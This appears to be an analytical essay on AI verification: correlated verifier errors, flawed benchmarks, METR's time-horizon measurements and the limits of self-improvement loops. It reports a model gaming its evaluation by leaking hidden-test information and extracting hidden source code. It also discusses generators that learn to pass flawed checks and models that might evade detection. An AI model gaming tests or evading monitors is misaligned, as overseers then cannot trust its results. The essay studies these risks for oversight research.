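Suppose every check misses the same 5% of flaws. Then at least 5% of flawed proofs will pass, however many checks the developers run.

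Repeated checks can also fall short when flaws are hard to spot but not invisible, as Han (2026) shows in *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses*. Early checks remove the obvious flaws, so later checks face mostly the ones that are hard to spot. The share of flawed proofs that survive therefore falls much more slowly than it would if the checks were independent. The last column below applies Han's formula to a verifier that finds 30% of flaws on average, with a correlation of 0.3 between two verdicts on the same flawed proof.

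| Number of checks | Flawed proofs that pass: independent checks | 5% of flaws invisible | Some flaws harder to see |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 71.5% | 70% |
| 8 | 5.8% | 10.5% | 27.5% |
| 16 | 0.3% | 5.3% | 17.9% |
| 64 | about 1 in 8 billion | 5.0% | 7.1% |

Han tested the theory only on simulated data, and the correlation in the table is an assumption. Developers could estimate it by checking each known flawed proof twice.

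As with OpenAI's 4,000 problems, a verifier that passes few flawed proofs can still accept more flawed proofs than correct ones when correct ones are rare. If only one candidate in a hundred is correct and the verifier passes 5% of flawed proofs, at least 83% of the proofs it accepts will be flawed. Mahdavi and colleagues asked GPT-5 to judge 48 fatally flawed proofs of two hard olympiad problems, and it accepted seven. If its errors were independent, a majority vote over five judgements should have cut that number to about one, but they found that voting did not solve the problem. The proofs came from a weaker model, GPT-OSS-120B, so a verifier can persistently miss even a weaker generator's mistakes.

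Correct proofs must also pass all 64 checks. If each check independently has a 1% chance of rejecting a correct proof, only 53% of correct proofs will pass. Han shows that extra checks can even make the accepted answers less reliable if the verifier rejects correct answers often enough.

DeepSeek's contest results are too few to show what share of the proofs its verifier accepts are flawed. Its model fully solved 20 problems across the three contests, and those proofs passed all 64 checks. Even if none of the 20 proofs was flawed, a sample that small is statistically compatible with up to about 14% of accepted proofs being flawed.

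### How much of their errors models share

Experiments with panels of AI judges suggest that shared errors are common. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) reports that the errors of nine judges had an average correlation of 0.39. All nine were wrong on 51 items, or 5.1% of the test, when independent errors would have produced less than one such item. Ambiguous items or faulty labels may explain some of these. The formula for the number of independent votes that a panel is worth, which *Blind to the Pivotal Vote* (2026) also uses, is

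k ÷ (1 + (k − 1)φ)

where k is the number of judges and φ is the average correlation of their errors. Nine judges come to 2.18 votes. At the same correlation, an unlimited number of judges would come to only 2.6.

Using different models as judges only partly reduces the errors they share. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) finds that ten judges provided only as much evidence as 3.51 independent ones. Judges that differed only in their training seed had error correlations of 0.36 to 0.39, while different models averaged 0.24, so switching models removed only about a third of the correlation. A verifier that adds little on average can still be useful. *Blind to the Pivotal Vote* points out that an extra source of evidence may matter mainly in a few close cases, where one vote changes the result.

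These panels judged other models' work, but verifiers have further trouble checking their own. *Verification Mirage* (2026) had six models judge wrong answers to questions about medical images without telling them who had written the answers. A model was more likely to accept a wrong answer if it had written that answer itself, even after the researchers allowed for lenient verifiers and for errors that fooled all the models. Han cites a 2025 study by Tsui in which 14 models missed an average of 64.5% of their own errors but caught the same errors when they came from another source. Checking in a fresh conversation may therefore remove some blind spots, but the models in the medical study also started fresh and still favoured their own mistakes. Lu and colleagues found the same leniency between models of one family.

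DeepSeek's contest search is the most exposed to this problem, because a single model wrote the proofs and ran all 64 checks. The automatic labelling carries a similar risk. If every check misses a flaw, the proof receives a 1, the verifier learns to accept that kind of flaw, and the generator is rewarded for repeating it. More computation can't correct the error, because the extra checks miss the same flaw.

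A verifier with different weaknesses can keep pace with a better generator. Han recommends changing the model family or the source of evidence once errors are highly correlated, for instance by running the code or using a formal proof checker. *Cheap Verifiers, Large Blind Spots* (2026) finds that adding different verifiers can greatly reduce the number of missed errors, but this takes much more checking because each verifier has to examine every answer. Random audits by a perfect checker took little checking but corrected little.

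Audits are more useful for measuring what the verifier misses. If 5% of accepted proofs are flawed, a random sample of 59 will include at least one flawed proof 95% of the time. Someone still has to recognise the flaw, which is slow work even for experts.

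## How far can the measured trends be projected?

The forecasts concern work on which a system outperforms everyone who might check it. Nobody can directly measure selection gain or error detection on such work, because scoring a verifier requires ground truth.

### Substitutes for ground truth

One way around this is to have a weak model stand in for the human overseer. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (2025) models contests between an overseer (the Guard) and a more capable opponent (Houdini). Song and colleagues run a similar test by pairing small verifiers with large generators. The experimenters have the right answers, which the weak model lacks, so they can score its verdicts.

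Projecting these trends to superhuman systems assumes that a small model compares to a large one roughly as people will compare to a superhuman system. Two models of the same family learned from similar text and tend to miss the same errors, which could make the small model a worse checker than a person. A person can also run an experiment or spend a month on one step. But the large model in these tests is still working on problems that people can solve, so people know how to recognise the kinds of mistakes it makes, and they might not know how to recognise those of a superhuman system.

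Another option is to use questions whose answers arrive later, such as the outcome of an election or a drug trial. Nobody knows the answer when the verifier gives its verdict, which is closer to the situation the forecasts describe. However, these questions are a biased sample. An open problem in mathematics enters the data only if someone solves it, so the hardest problems are left out. Also, if answers take two years to arrive, the newest generator in the data is always two years old.

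Formally checkable problems avoid the delay. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, assembled 68 open problems with statements written in Lean. Fifty of the statements came from a Google project, and Epoch had AI write the other 18. They passed an initial review, but Epoch notes that its staff are not Lean experts and that the statements may contain errors.

Lean could also supply the ground truth for testing other verifiers. Researchers could ask an AI reader to judge a written proof that no person can follow, then check whether the theorem also has a Lean proof. That would extend the measurements past human ability, at least in mathematics. But as the Cambridge team showed with Navier–Stokes, a Lean proof can confirm a theorem without confirming the written argument for it, so the test would mark an AI reader wrong for correctly rejecting a faulty argument. Projecting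 from these results also requires a larger assumption, that a verifier's record on formal mathematics carries over to work that nobody can formalise.

### Faulty answer keys

Even answer keys become less reliable near the limit of what experts can do. FrontierMath is a set of problems that expert mathematicians wrote and vetted, and a typical one takes a specialist several hours. In June 2026, Epoch AI released a new version that addressed errors in 42% of the problems, correcting 135 and removing 12, which left 338 (*FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*).

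The corrections seem to have raised the scores a great deal. GPT-5.4 Pro solved 50% of the problems in the three easier tiers of the old version, or about 145 of 290 private problems, according to Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*. Doroshenko's newsletter lists the same model at 82.5% on the new version, or about 235 of 285. Epoch corrected 123 problems in these tiers, more than enough to account for the 90 extra successes, although a change in test settings may have contributed. If the corrections explain the whole rise, most of the model's apparent errors on the old version were due to flaws in the test.

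Errors like these also distort measurements of verifiers, and the distortion grows as generators improve. Suppose the answer key is wrong for 5% of problems, so that every right answer to those problems counts as wrong, and a verifier accepts all right answers and catches 70% of real errors. If the generator is actually right half the time, the measured detection rate would be 67%. If it is right 95% of the time, nearly half of the supposed errors would be right answers, and the measured rate would be 36%, even though the verifier still catches 70% of real errors.

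Faulty answer keys could explain part of the fall that Zhou and colleagues measured, especially since they kept only problems that every generator had got wrong at least once. A problem with a faulty key is very likely to pass that filter, because even a generator that always solves it is marked wrong. The number of such problems in their benchmarks is unknown, so the size of the effect is too.

Programming benchmarks use software tests to check answers, but these tests have both rejected correct code and accepted incorrect code. SWE-bench Verified contains 500 real software problems that engineers had already screened for quality. OpenAI audited 138 of them that one of its models did not consistently solve, and still found material flaws in 59.4% of those audited (*Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities*, 2026). Many tests required details that the problem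 description never mentioned. One imported a function called "get_annotation", so a working solution that named it something else failed.

The flawed problems make up about 16% of the benchmark, so a model that could solve only the sound ones would score at most about 84%. Leading models had reached 80.9% and their progress had slowed, which could easily have been mistaken for a limit on their abilities. Training on the answers made the scores even harder to interpret. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible, and in at least one case its reasoning drew on release notes that described the required change.

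OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement, then withdrew the recommendation later in 2026. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's 731 public tasks are broken. An AI-assisted review found 200 broken tasks, while human engineers found 249. The two reviews differed most over tests that check too little and let incomplete work pass. This was the problem engineers chose most often for 9.4% of the tasks, compared with 4.1% in the AI-assisted review. Scoring a verifier against such tests would count its correct rejection of incomplete work as an error.

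The best models had reached 80.3% on this benchmark, which is surprisingly high given how many of its tasks are broken. Some solutions passed because the tests were too loose, and strict tests still accept some correct solutions. Models may have passed other tasks by copying. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis had already dropped the benchmark because some models copied solutions from the projects' histories.

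OpenAI points out that better models also make flaws in a benchmark easier to find. This helps, but using models to correct a benchmark makes its ground truth depend partly on AI verifiers. If the auditing model shares a blind spot with the verifier being tested, the corrected answer key will hide the verifier's mistake.

Even expert graders may not agree on an exact score for research-level problems. Howlett (2026) reports in *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet* that the best model got "six or seven of the 10" problems basically right.

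### One model, three scores

How to score cheating can matter more than anything else about a measurement. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, estimates a model's time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long it takes skilled people, that the model completes half the time. In June 2026, METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that often exploited faults in the test environment or used forbidden strategies. METR's result depended on what it did with those attempts:

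| Treatment of cheating attempts | Time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | over 270 hours | beyond the range METR considers reliable |

METR doesn't regard any of these as a robust measurement, and the highest is about 24 times the lowest. In January, one of the main researchers on the time-horizon work wrote in a post published by METR (2026) that horizons had grown about sixfold in nine months, and warned that many people overstate the precision of the measurements. At that pace, a factor of 24 corresponds to about 16 months, so the scoring decision alone could move a forecast by more than a year.

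None of the usual ways to handle attempts that cheat is clearly right. Such an attempt doesn't show whether the model can do the task. Discarding these attempts left METR with no data for several of the long tasks that are most useful for measuring a strong model.

The test also has too few tasks at this level. It has about 230, none longer than 30 hours, according to an analysis METR (2026) published in March. Claude Opus 4.6, the leading model at the time, had a horizon of 12 hours. Using only the tasks METR had kept private reduced this to about 7 hours, mostly because it removed a few optimisation tasks that the model did unusually well on. Anthropic, the model's developer, told METR that it had not trained the model on the public tasks, and METR suspects the difference just shows how much a few tasks can affect the estimate.

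These results measure what models can do, not how well anyone can check their work. But measuring the generator–verifier gap on long tasks also requires a correct verdict on each attempt and enough tasks of the right difficulty, and both are currently missing.

### A straight line that has to bend

Even with perfect answer keys, a trend can continue in many ways. Song and colleagues conjecture that relative selection gain rises linearly with the logarithm of training compute. Relative gain can't exceed 100%, the point at which filtering removes every error, so the rise can't stay linear indefinitely.

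The results for the Qwen-1.5 models on grade-school mathematics reveal little about where the trend levels off. The table shows three curves fitted to the seven measured models, using model size as a stand-in for compute. One is a straight line, and the other two are S-shaped curves that level off at 20% and 100%. All values are percentages.

| Parameters (billions) | Measured relative gain | Straight line | Levels off at 20% | Levels off at 100% |
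|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −0.1 | −0.2 | 1.7 | 1.9 |
| 4 | 6.9 | 5.2 | 5.0 | 4.5 |
| 14 | 8.0 | 8.5 | 8.2 | 7.6 |
| 72 | 15.0 | 12.8 | 13.0 | 14.3 |
| 720 | no data | 19 | 18 | 31 |
| 72,000 | no data | 31 | 20 | 77 |

Each curve typically misses the measured values by about 1.5 points, so the data give no reason to prefer one. For a model a thousand times as large as the biggest one tested, the curves predict relative gains of 20%, 31% and 77%. Filtering would leave four out of five errors under the lowest prediction and fewer than one in four under the highest.

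The 100% limit is also too distant to help. The straight line gains about six points for every tenfold increase in size, so it would reach 100% only after more than 14 further tenfold increases. The verifier's error rate usually sets a much lower limit. On a single prompt, as the generator approaches perfect accuracy, relative gain approaches

1 − (share of wrong answers accepted ÷ share of right answers accepted)

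This comes to 56% for the verifier in the first worked example, which accepted 90% of right answers and 40% of wrong ones, but only 15% for a verifier that accepts 98% of right answers and 83% of wrong ones. The curve that levels off at 20% is therefore plausible. Whether relative gain rises above such a level depends on error detection, which a fit to past values of relative gain doesn't measure.

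The time horizon was similarly sensitive in METR's March analysis, where different reasonable curves changed Claude Opus 4.6's result by a factor of about 1.5. In one check, the analyst changed the data so that the model succeeded at every task shorter than 15 minutes. The estimated horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the altered results were strictly better than the real ones, because without failures on short tasks the fitted curve could drop more steeply at the long end.

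The main datasets on the gap have other limits too:

| Dataset | Models | Questions | Answers and judgements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Song and colleagues | Base models with up to 72 billion parameters, none newer than Qwen-2.5 | 6,320 in mathematics | 128 answers per question, one judgement of each |
| Zhou and colleagues | 14 open models with up to 72 billion parameters, plus GPT-4o | 4,444 in three subjects | Up to 8 answers per question from each model, one judgement of each |
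| Pandit and colleagues | Three generators from 2025, 29 verifiers | 80 olympiad-level problems | 200 solutions, graded step by step |
| Jain | Two small commercial models | 86 in competition mathematics | 8 answers per question |

The two studies with the most questions use older models, while the newer models Jain tested answered only 86 problems. Having many questions also doesn't help much in determining the shape of a trend across models. The Qwen-1.5 family supplies seven data points, and its largest model is 144 times the size of its smallest, a little over two powers of ten. Projecting to a model a thousand times larger extends the trend by three more powers of ten.

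Prompting also limits the results. Song and colleagues gave each model four worked examples and let it write at most 512 tokens, roughly 400 words. For FrontierMath, Epoch lets a model use up to a million tokens on one problem and run programs as it works. A verifier with those resources might behave very differently. Song and colleagues also reported results at the filtering thresholds that had worked best, which probably overstates the gains slightly. They did find the same patterns at several levels of randomness in the models' output. They describe their scaling analysis as primarily observational.

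The "hard" problems in Zhou and colleagues' study are also easier than the name suggests. The researchers defined a problem's difficulty by how often their 15 models solved it. The plateau in verifier accuracy comes from problems the models solved, on average, between 10% and 30% of the time. Work that no available model or person can do is well outside that range.

### When does error detection improve?

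Instead of extending one curve for the gap, a forecaster can treat verifier and generator separately. Suppose that the error-detection rate D rises with the verifier's strength V at a rate a, and falls with the generator's strength G at a rate b:

D = constant + aV − bG

(Here a is a rate of change, not the acceptance rate.) If the verifier's strength grows by ΔV over some period and the generator's by ΔG, detection changes by aΔV − bΔG. It therefore improves only while

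aΔV > bΔG

Detection rises by a for each unit of verifier progress and falls by b for each unit of generator progress. If b is twice a, the verifier has to improve twice as fast as the generator to keep detection steady. When a model checks its own work and its generating and checking abilities improve at the same rate, detection improves only if a is larger than b. If only the generator improves, detection falls for any positive b.

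A detection rate can't go below 0% or above 100%, so the straight-line version works only for small changes. Odds work better for large ones. In Zhou and colleagues' example, detection fell from 68% with the weaker generator to 17% with the stronger one, so the odds of catching an error fell from about 2:1 to about 1:5. To restore the original rate, a replacement verifier would need about ten times the original verifier's odds of catching the stronger generator's errors.

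*Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* uses a version of this idea. It measures the Guard and Houdini with Elo, the rating system used in chess, where the difference between two players' ratings determines their odds of winning. Each player's rating in a particular game rises with its general ability at its own slope. These slopes correspond to a and b and can differ between games.

Zhou and colleagues' results suggest that a and b are not constant, which makes the condition harder to project. GPT-4o caught more errors than the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B when the generator was weak, but this advantage shrank as the generator became stronger. On the reasoning questions in ordinary language, Qwen2.5-7B caught more of the strongest generator's errors than GPT-4o did. So a seems to fall as G rises, and extra verifier strength seems to help least with strong generators, where a forecaster would most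 want to rely on it.

However, the reasoning models that judged the olympiad solutions in Pandit and colleagues' study did far better than older models, so *a* also depends on how developers train the verifier. A forecast that assumes *a* is fixed or falls steadily would miss the effect of a new training method. Nobody has yet measured *a* and *b* on the same tasks across several generations of leading models, as the race condition requires.

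### Catching fewer errors and accepting fewer errors

A falling detection rate doesn't necessarily mean that more wrong answers get through, because stronger generators make fewer mistakes. The table combines Zhou and colleagues' two detection rates with illustrative figures for accuracy and acceptance.

| Per 100 answers | Weaker generator | Stronger generator |
|---|---|---|
| Right before checking | 60 | 95 |
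| Acceptance rate for correct answers | 90% | 98% |
| Error-detection rate | 68% | 17% |
| Right answers accepted | 54.0 | 93.1 |
| Wrong answers accepted | 12.8 | 4.2 |
| Wrong answers caught | 27.2 | 0.9 |
| Share of accepted answers that are wrong | 19% | 4% |

Someone who uses the accepted answers is much better off with the stronger generator, even though the verifier is only a quarter as likely to catch each of its errors. For ordinary work with accidental mistakes, the error rate among accepted answers may be all that matters.

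However, almost none of that improvement comes from checking. The verifier lowers the share of wrong answers from 5% to about 4%, a drop of less than one percentage point. That low error rate depends on the assumption that the generator is right 95% of the time, which the verifier can barely test. On harder work, where the generator is right less often, the same verifier would let most of the additional errors through.

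This reassurance no longer holds if something selects for errors that pass. Suppose developers train the stronger generator to get its answers accepted. On average, a wrong answer passes 83% of the time and a right one 98%, so training still favours right answers. But if the generator finds a kind of wrong answer that passes 99% of the time, training will favour that kind instead. If half of its answers are then of this kind and the rest are right, about half of the accepted answers will be wrong. The overall pass rate will have risen from 97.3% to 98.5%, so anyone watching only the pass rate would conclude that the model had improved.

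A generator that deliberately submits faulty work could do the same without further training. It could also make only a few errors and place them where they do the most harm, in which case even a 4% average would be a poor measure of the risk.

METR's test of GPT-5.6 Sol gives real examples of answers that pass without doing the task. In one case, the model put code into its intermediate submissions that revealed information about the hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. METR could count the attempts it caught as failures, but its count leaves out any it missed. METR warns that if later models show much less misbehaviour, it could be because they have learned to evade detection.

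## What do the trends imply for self-improvement, and how have forecasters used them?

A model that can pick out its better answers can learn from them. It writes many answers to each question, judges them itself, and trains on those that pass. The slightly better model then repeats the process. If each round improved both its answers and its judgement, it could keep getting better without new data from people.

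Song and colleagues describe what one round achieves with an inequality:

accuracy after training − accuracy before ≥ selection gain − training error

Training error is how far the trained model falls short of the filtered answers it learned from. The answers also have to vary, because there is nothing to choose between if they are all the same. The inequality covers a single round. The next round starts with a different generator that makes different mistakes, so a gain now doesn't guarantee another later.

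### Why the gain runs out

Song and colleagues ran the self-improvement loop on four Qwen-1.5 models of 7 to 72 billion parameters, using GSM8K problems and yes-or-no judgements. At the start, filtering raised accuracy by 1.8 to 4.1 points. Within two or three rounds the gain was close to zero for all four models, and the largest didn't keep improving for noticeably longer than the smallest. So although relative gain rises with training compute, this doesn't imply that bigger models can benefit from more rounds.

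A large initial gain doesn't imply continued improvement either. The multiple-choice method initially gave the 7-billion-parameter model a gain of about 7 points, compared with 4 from yes-or-no judgements, but one round of training used up nearly all of it. Some of the measured improvement also came from formatting rather than judgement. After one round, the two smaller models did better than the filtered answers they had trained on, because they had learned to put their final answers in the format the test required.

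The gain from filtering can disappear while many answers are still wrong. Suppose that 60% of a model's answers to a question are right, 30% contain a mistake it can recognise, and 10% contain a mistake it can't. Filtering removes the 30%, which leaves 60 right answers out of 70, or 86%. If the model learns to reproduce that mix, all its remaining errors are ones it accepts, so the next round of filtering adds nothing.

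Further rounds can even raise the share of wrong answers. If the model accepts 95% of the remaining wrong answers but only 80% of the right ones, that share grows each time, from 14% to about 48% after ten more rounds.

Song and colleagues found signs of this in the 7-billion-parameter model. With each round, it became more likely to solve a problem in a few attempts, but less likely to solve it at least once in many attempts. Both can happen if the model becomes more reliable on some questions and loses rare correct answers on others. For example, if it answers one question correctly 50% of the time and another 5% of the time, and training changes these rates to 95% and 1%, its average accuracy rises from 27.5% to 48%. But its chance of getting the second question right at least once in 32 attempts falls from 81% to 28%.

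To find the cause, the researchers replaced the model's own judgements with either the true answers or the judgements of the 72-billion-parameter model. The loss of coverage stopped with the true answers but continued with the larger model's judgements, because that model also accepted some wrong answers and the smaller model converged on them. A stronger but still imperfect verifier can therefore leave the loop with the same weakness.

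### The solver–verifier equations

Sun, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Modeling of Large Language Model Self-Improvement Training Dynamics Through Solver-Verifier Gap*, describe the loop with equations borrowed from the idea of potential energy in physics. Their "solver" is the generator. They measure its ability by U_s, the model's average uncertainty about the answers it writes, and the verifier's ability by U_v, its average uncertainty about the answers it selects. Lower values count as better. The gap is G = U_s − U_v, and the two quantities change as training continues:

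dU_s/dt = −αE

dU_v/dt = −βE

E ≈ kG − b

E is the force that drives improvement, and it weakens as the gap shrinks. The constants α and β determine how strongly the solver and the verifier respond to it, while k and b are fitted to the data. Sun and colleagues assume that the solver improves faster than the verifier, so α is larger than β. The gap then shrinks exponentially, quickly at first and then more slowly, towards b/k. The solver's uncertainty also approaches a limit:

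final U_s = initial U_s − α ÷ (α − β) × (initial gap − b/k)

The solver can improve more if the initial gap is larger or if the verifier improves almost as fast as the solver. If b is zero, the solver's total improvement is twice the initial gap when the verifier improves half as fast, and ten times the initial gap when it improves 90% as fast.

The limit depends on the assumption that α is larger than β. If the two were equal, the gap would stay the same and the solver would improve at a steady rate until its uncertainty reached zero. If β were larger, improvement would accelerate. Because Sun and colleagues assume the condition that makes self-improvement level off, we can't use their equations to determine whether it will. But the equations do show that a forecaster would need to measure how much the verifier improves for each improvement in the generator. Methods that train the two together,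 as DeepSeek did, are in effect attempts to raise β.

In experiments with small Phi and Llama models, training did level off. Over ten rounds, Phi-4-mini's accuracy rose from 30.3% to 45.1% on the MATH problems and from 73.4% to 88.5% on GSM8K. The model trained on these same problems without seeing their answers. Exponential curves accounted for more than 90% of the variation in the model's uncertainty.

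That fit is weaker evidence than it sounds, because many smooth curves that flatten out look roughly exponential over ten points. The verifier discards answers with low marks and chooses the remaining answer that the model is most certain about, adjusted for length, which would tend to produce a positive gap in uncertainty even if the marks were worthless. Training then directly reduces uncertainty about the chosen answers. A model that grew more confident in its mistakes would count as more capable by this measure, so the rise in accuracy is better evidence of improvement than the fall in uncertainty.

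Sun and colleagues also compared versions of a 1-billion-parameter model at different stages of development. They estimated α at 146 for a version with only basic tuning and 16 for one that had also received extra mathematics training and reinforcement learning. This fits the earlier finding that Qwen3 and DeepSeek models gain almost nothing from checking their own answers. Developers may have used up much of the gap before releasing a model.

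### How close self-training comes to training on true answers

Qi, Baby and colleagues (2026), in *On the Generalization Gap in Self-Evolving Language Model Reasoning*, compared self-training with the same training on true answers. They used knights-and-knaves puzzles, in which each person either always tells the truth or always lies, and the solver must work out which from their statements. They trained three sizes of Google's Gemma 3 on puzzles with two or three people, then tested them on puzzles with up to eight.

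In the simplest method, the model judged each of its solutions several times, and the researchers kept only the solutions on which its verdicts mostly agreed. They then trained the model to prefer the solutions it had accepted over those it had rejected. In another method, the model criticised and rewrote a solution until it accepted the result. The table gives accuracy after one round of training, using the method and setting that worked best for each model size.

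| Parameters (billions) | Before training | Self-training | Training on true answers | Share of the improvement recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.8% | 8.4% | 12.5% | 13% |
| 4 | 31.0% | 42.2% | 46.6% | 72% |
| 12 | 47.5% | 52.8% | 53.6% | 87% |

The smallest model could learn from correct labels but could hardly produce them. Its accuracy fell in most settings, to 5.6% in one case, and when it revised its work it often turned correct solutions into incorrect ones. Qi and colleagues suggest that a model needs to start at about 30% accuracy on these puzzles before its judgements help more than they hurt. That threshold is based on three models from one family, and other researchers have reported self-improvement in models with only 1.5 billion parameters.

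The last column measures how close the models came to matching a single round of training with true answers. The larger models' results look encouraging, but they don't show how far the models could keep improving alone. When the 4-billion model repeated the simplest method, its best accuracy after each of three rounds was 40.7%, 43.3% and 44.1%, and some settings for the third round lowered it to about 40%. Choosing the best setting from test results also makes the loop look better than it would if nobody had the answers.

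When the researchers gave the same model a second round with true answers after one round of self-training, its accuracy reached 53.2%. In a related experiment, training moved from puzzles with two or three people to puzzles with four or five:

| Labels on the easier puzzles | Labels on the harder puzzles | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| The model's own | The model's own | 44.8% |
| True answers | The model's own | 48.0% |
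| The model's own | True answers | 53.3% |
| True answers | True answers | 53.3% |

The model performed just as well when it labelled the easier puzzles itself, as long as it later received correct answers to the harder ones. If this holds elsewhere, developers could save outside checks for work near the limit of a model's ability, though such checks are hardest to obtain there.

Qi and colleagues found that self-training hardly changed the share of puzzles the model could solve at least once in 32 attempts. They conclude that self-training mainly makes a model more reliable at things it can already do. Gains were small when they trained on prompts from a wider collection, which included proofs and scientific questions without automatic checks. The 4-billion-parameter model gained 1.6 points on a set of competition problems and lost 0.2 on GSM8K. The researchers suspect that the model couldn't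 distinguish sound solutions from plausible but flawed ones, though they couldn't rule out that the new prompts differed too much from the tests.

### What outside information changes

In self-training, a model judges its answers using what it has already learned, so errors it makes with high confidence persist through every round. A failed test or an unexpected experimental result can provide new information that corrects these errors.

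*Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni et al., 2026) surveys systems that try to automate research and finds that the clearest successes have such a check. FunSearch, which made advances in mathematics by writing programs, ran every program before keeping it. Eureka writes the scoring code used in reinforcement learning and keeps a new version only if it measurably improves training. In chemistry, by contrast, ChemCrow's developers reported that GPT-4 couldn't reliably tell correct results from flawed ones.

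Running a physical experiment doesn't always settle whether an AI system's result is correct, because someone still has to interpret the measurements. Researchers reported that a robotic laboratory called A-Lab had made dozens of inorganic compounds, but others later questioned whether it had identified them correctly.

Another model can also supply outside information if it is better at the task. Sun and colleagues replaced some of the answers their small models had selected with answers from the much larger DeepSeek-V3. This raised final accuracy on MATH by 1.2 points for Phi-4-mini and 3.4 points for Llama-3.2-3B. On GSM8K, it made almost no difference for Phi-4-mini and lowered Llama-3.2-3B's accuracy by 0.8 points. Both small models had already reached about 89% on GSM8K by self-training, and DeepSeek-V3 itself solved only 91% of the problems, so its answers left little room for improvement.

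They found that it made little difference whether the models received the outside answers early, late or evenly throughout training. True answers did help more in the second stage of the puzzle experiment, but they also covered harder puzzles at that stage, so difficulty may explain the difference better than timing.

Self-improvement has limits even with outside checks. If none of a model's attempts at a problem is correct, a perfect checker rejects them all and the model has no successful example to learn from. Gains can also shrink even when the checker is reliable, as they did each round when Lai and colleagues used a program to check integrals. To keep improving, a model needs problems that are hard enough to teach it something but easy enough for it to solve occasionally, and a checker that stays reliable as the model trains against it.

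### Forecasts of rapid self-improvement

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in *Situational Awareness* (2024) that AI systems might be able to do the work of AI researchers by about 2027. Millions of copies could then make a decade of progress in a year or less. His argument rests mainly on trends in computing power and algorithms, along with the hope that models can learn from their own attempts once human text runs short. He also claims that judging work is easier than producing it, citing the everyday experience that judging a paper is much faster than writing one. He uses this claim mostly as a reason to think people can oversee AI, and he doesn't use measurements of the gap to estimate how fast models could improve themselves.

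In *AI 2027*, a scenario by Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025), a fictional company spends large amounts of computing power to get better answers from a model, then trains a new model to produce answers of that quality with less computing power. Repeating this is a version of the self-training loop. The scenario notes that such methods had worked on mathematics and programming because those tasks have checkable answers. In early 2027, the company's models become good enough at judging less clear-cut work for it to use the method much more widely.

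That step is an assumption. It may prove correct, since the reasoning models that Pandit and colleagues tested were far better at finding flaws in proofs than older models. But self-training results are least encouraging for this kind of work. Models gained most where answers were easy to check, and very little from prompts that included questions without checkable answers. Evidence for the scenario would have to show that models can select better research plans or designs, judged by an independent standard, and that training on their selections keeps helping after the first few rounds.

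The timelines forecast published with *AI 2027* added a delay for AI systems to learn to work without outside feedback. The forecasters estimated the length of this delay themselves rather than deriving it from experiments on verification. The group's later model, from December 2025, tracks the automation of coding and the growth of "research taste", roughly the skill of choosing and interpreting experiments. That skill includes some verification, because a researcher has to recognise a misleading result. But the model has no separate variable for how well AI systems judge work compared with how well they produce it, so it can't show what would happen if one improved faster than the other.

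The group relies heavily on METR's time horizon, which METR can measure only on tasks whose results it can score. Forecasters who extend the trend to all of AI research therefore either assume that models will do about as well on work that is harder to score, or use their judgement to adjust for the difference.

### Forecasts in which checking becomes the bottleneck

Catalini and colleagues expect the work that AI can do cheaply to grow faster than the work people can afford to check. The forecast follows from their formulas for the two costs, which in simplified form are:

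cost to automate = complexity of the task ÷ (computing power × available knowledge)

cost to verify = expert's wage × time until errors show ÷ expert's experience

In the formulas, doubling the available computing power halves the cost to automate and leaves the cost to verify unchanged. Automation will therefore outpace verification as long as computing power keeps growing and human expertise grows slowly. The formulas express this view clearly but don't test it.

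The most doubtful assumption in Catalini and colleagues' model is that computing power can't make verification cheaper. Proof assistants, tests and AI reviewers all use computing power to check work, and Saad-Falcon and colleagues made one kind of checking far cheaper. Catalini and colleagues argue that using AI to check AI creates false confidence because the systems share blind spots, and the errors shared by panels of AI judges support that concern. But AI reviewers can still catch errors outside their shared blind spots, so a model that leaves out AI reviewers probably exaggerates how fast the gap grows.

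They also argue that automation could reduce the supply of human experts. People learn to check a kind of work by doing it, and companies may stop hiring juniors once AI can do their tasks. If experts become scarce, their wages could rise faster than experience speeds up their checking.

The measurements cited in support mostly concern production. Murray, in *Seeing real value from AI depends on being able to verify its outputs*, reports that the researchers point to AI coding scores on SWE-bench, which rose from 4.4% to 71.7% in a year, and to the growing length of tasks that AI systems can complete. Neither measures how well or how cheaply people check AI work. SWE-bench is also an awkward example because it uses automatic tests to grade solutions. Murray also mentions that employment fell by about 16% among younger workers in jobs exposed to AI. That is relevant to the supply of future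 experts, but it doesn't show that verification has become worse.

Economists have also modelled the whole feedback loop in AI research, from better models to better algorithms and back to better models. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, ask when it could make progress accelerate without more researchers or computing power from outside. Under their simplifying assumptions, this requires:

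return to research × effect of AI capability on research effort × effect of better algorithms on AI capability > 1

Each factor is an elasticity, the percentage change in one quantity caused by a 1% change in another. The return to research compares growth in algorithmic efficiency with growth in research effort. Existing estimates put the third factor at about 6.5 when capability is derived from Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. If the return to research is about 1, the middle factor must exceed 1 ÷ 6.5, or about 0.15. This matches the paper's threshold that each additional point on the index must raise research productivity by at least 15%.

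Cunningham and colleagues estimate that each point has raised it by about 9% since coding agents appeared. That would make the loop about three-fifths as strong as it needs to be, although they think it is getting stronger. Two of the economists call the calibration "very loose" in a METR note (2026) and say they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

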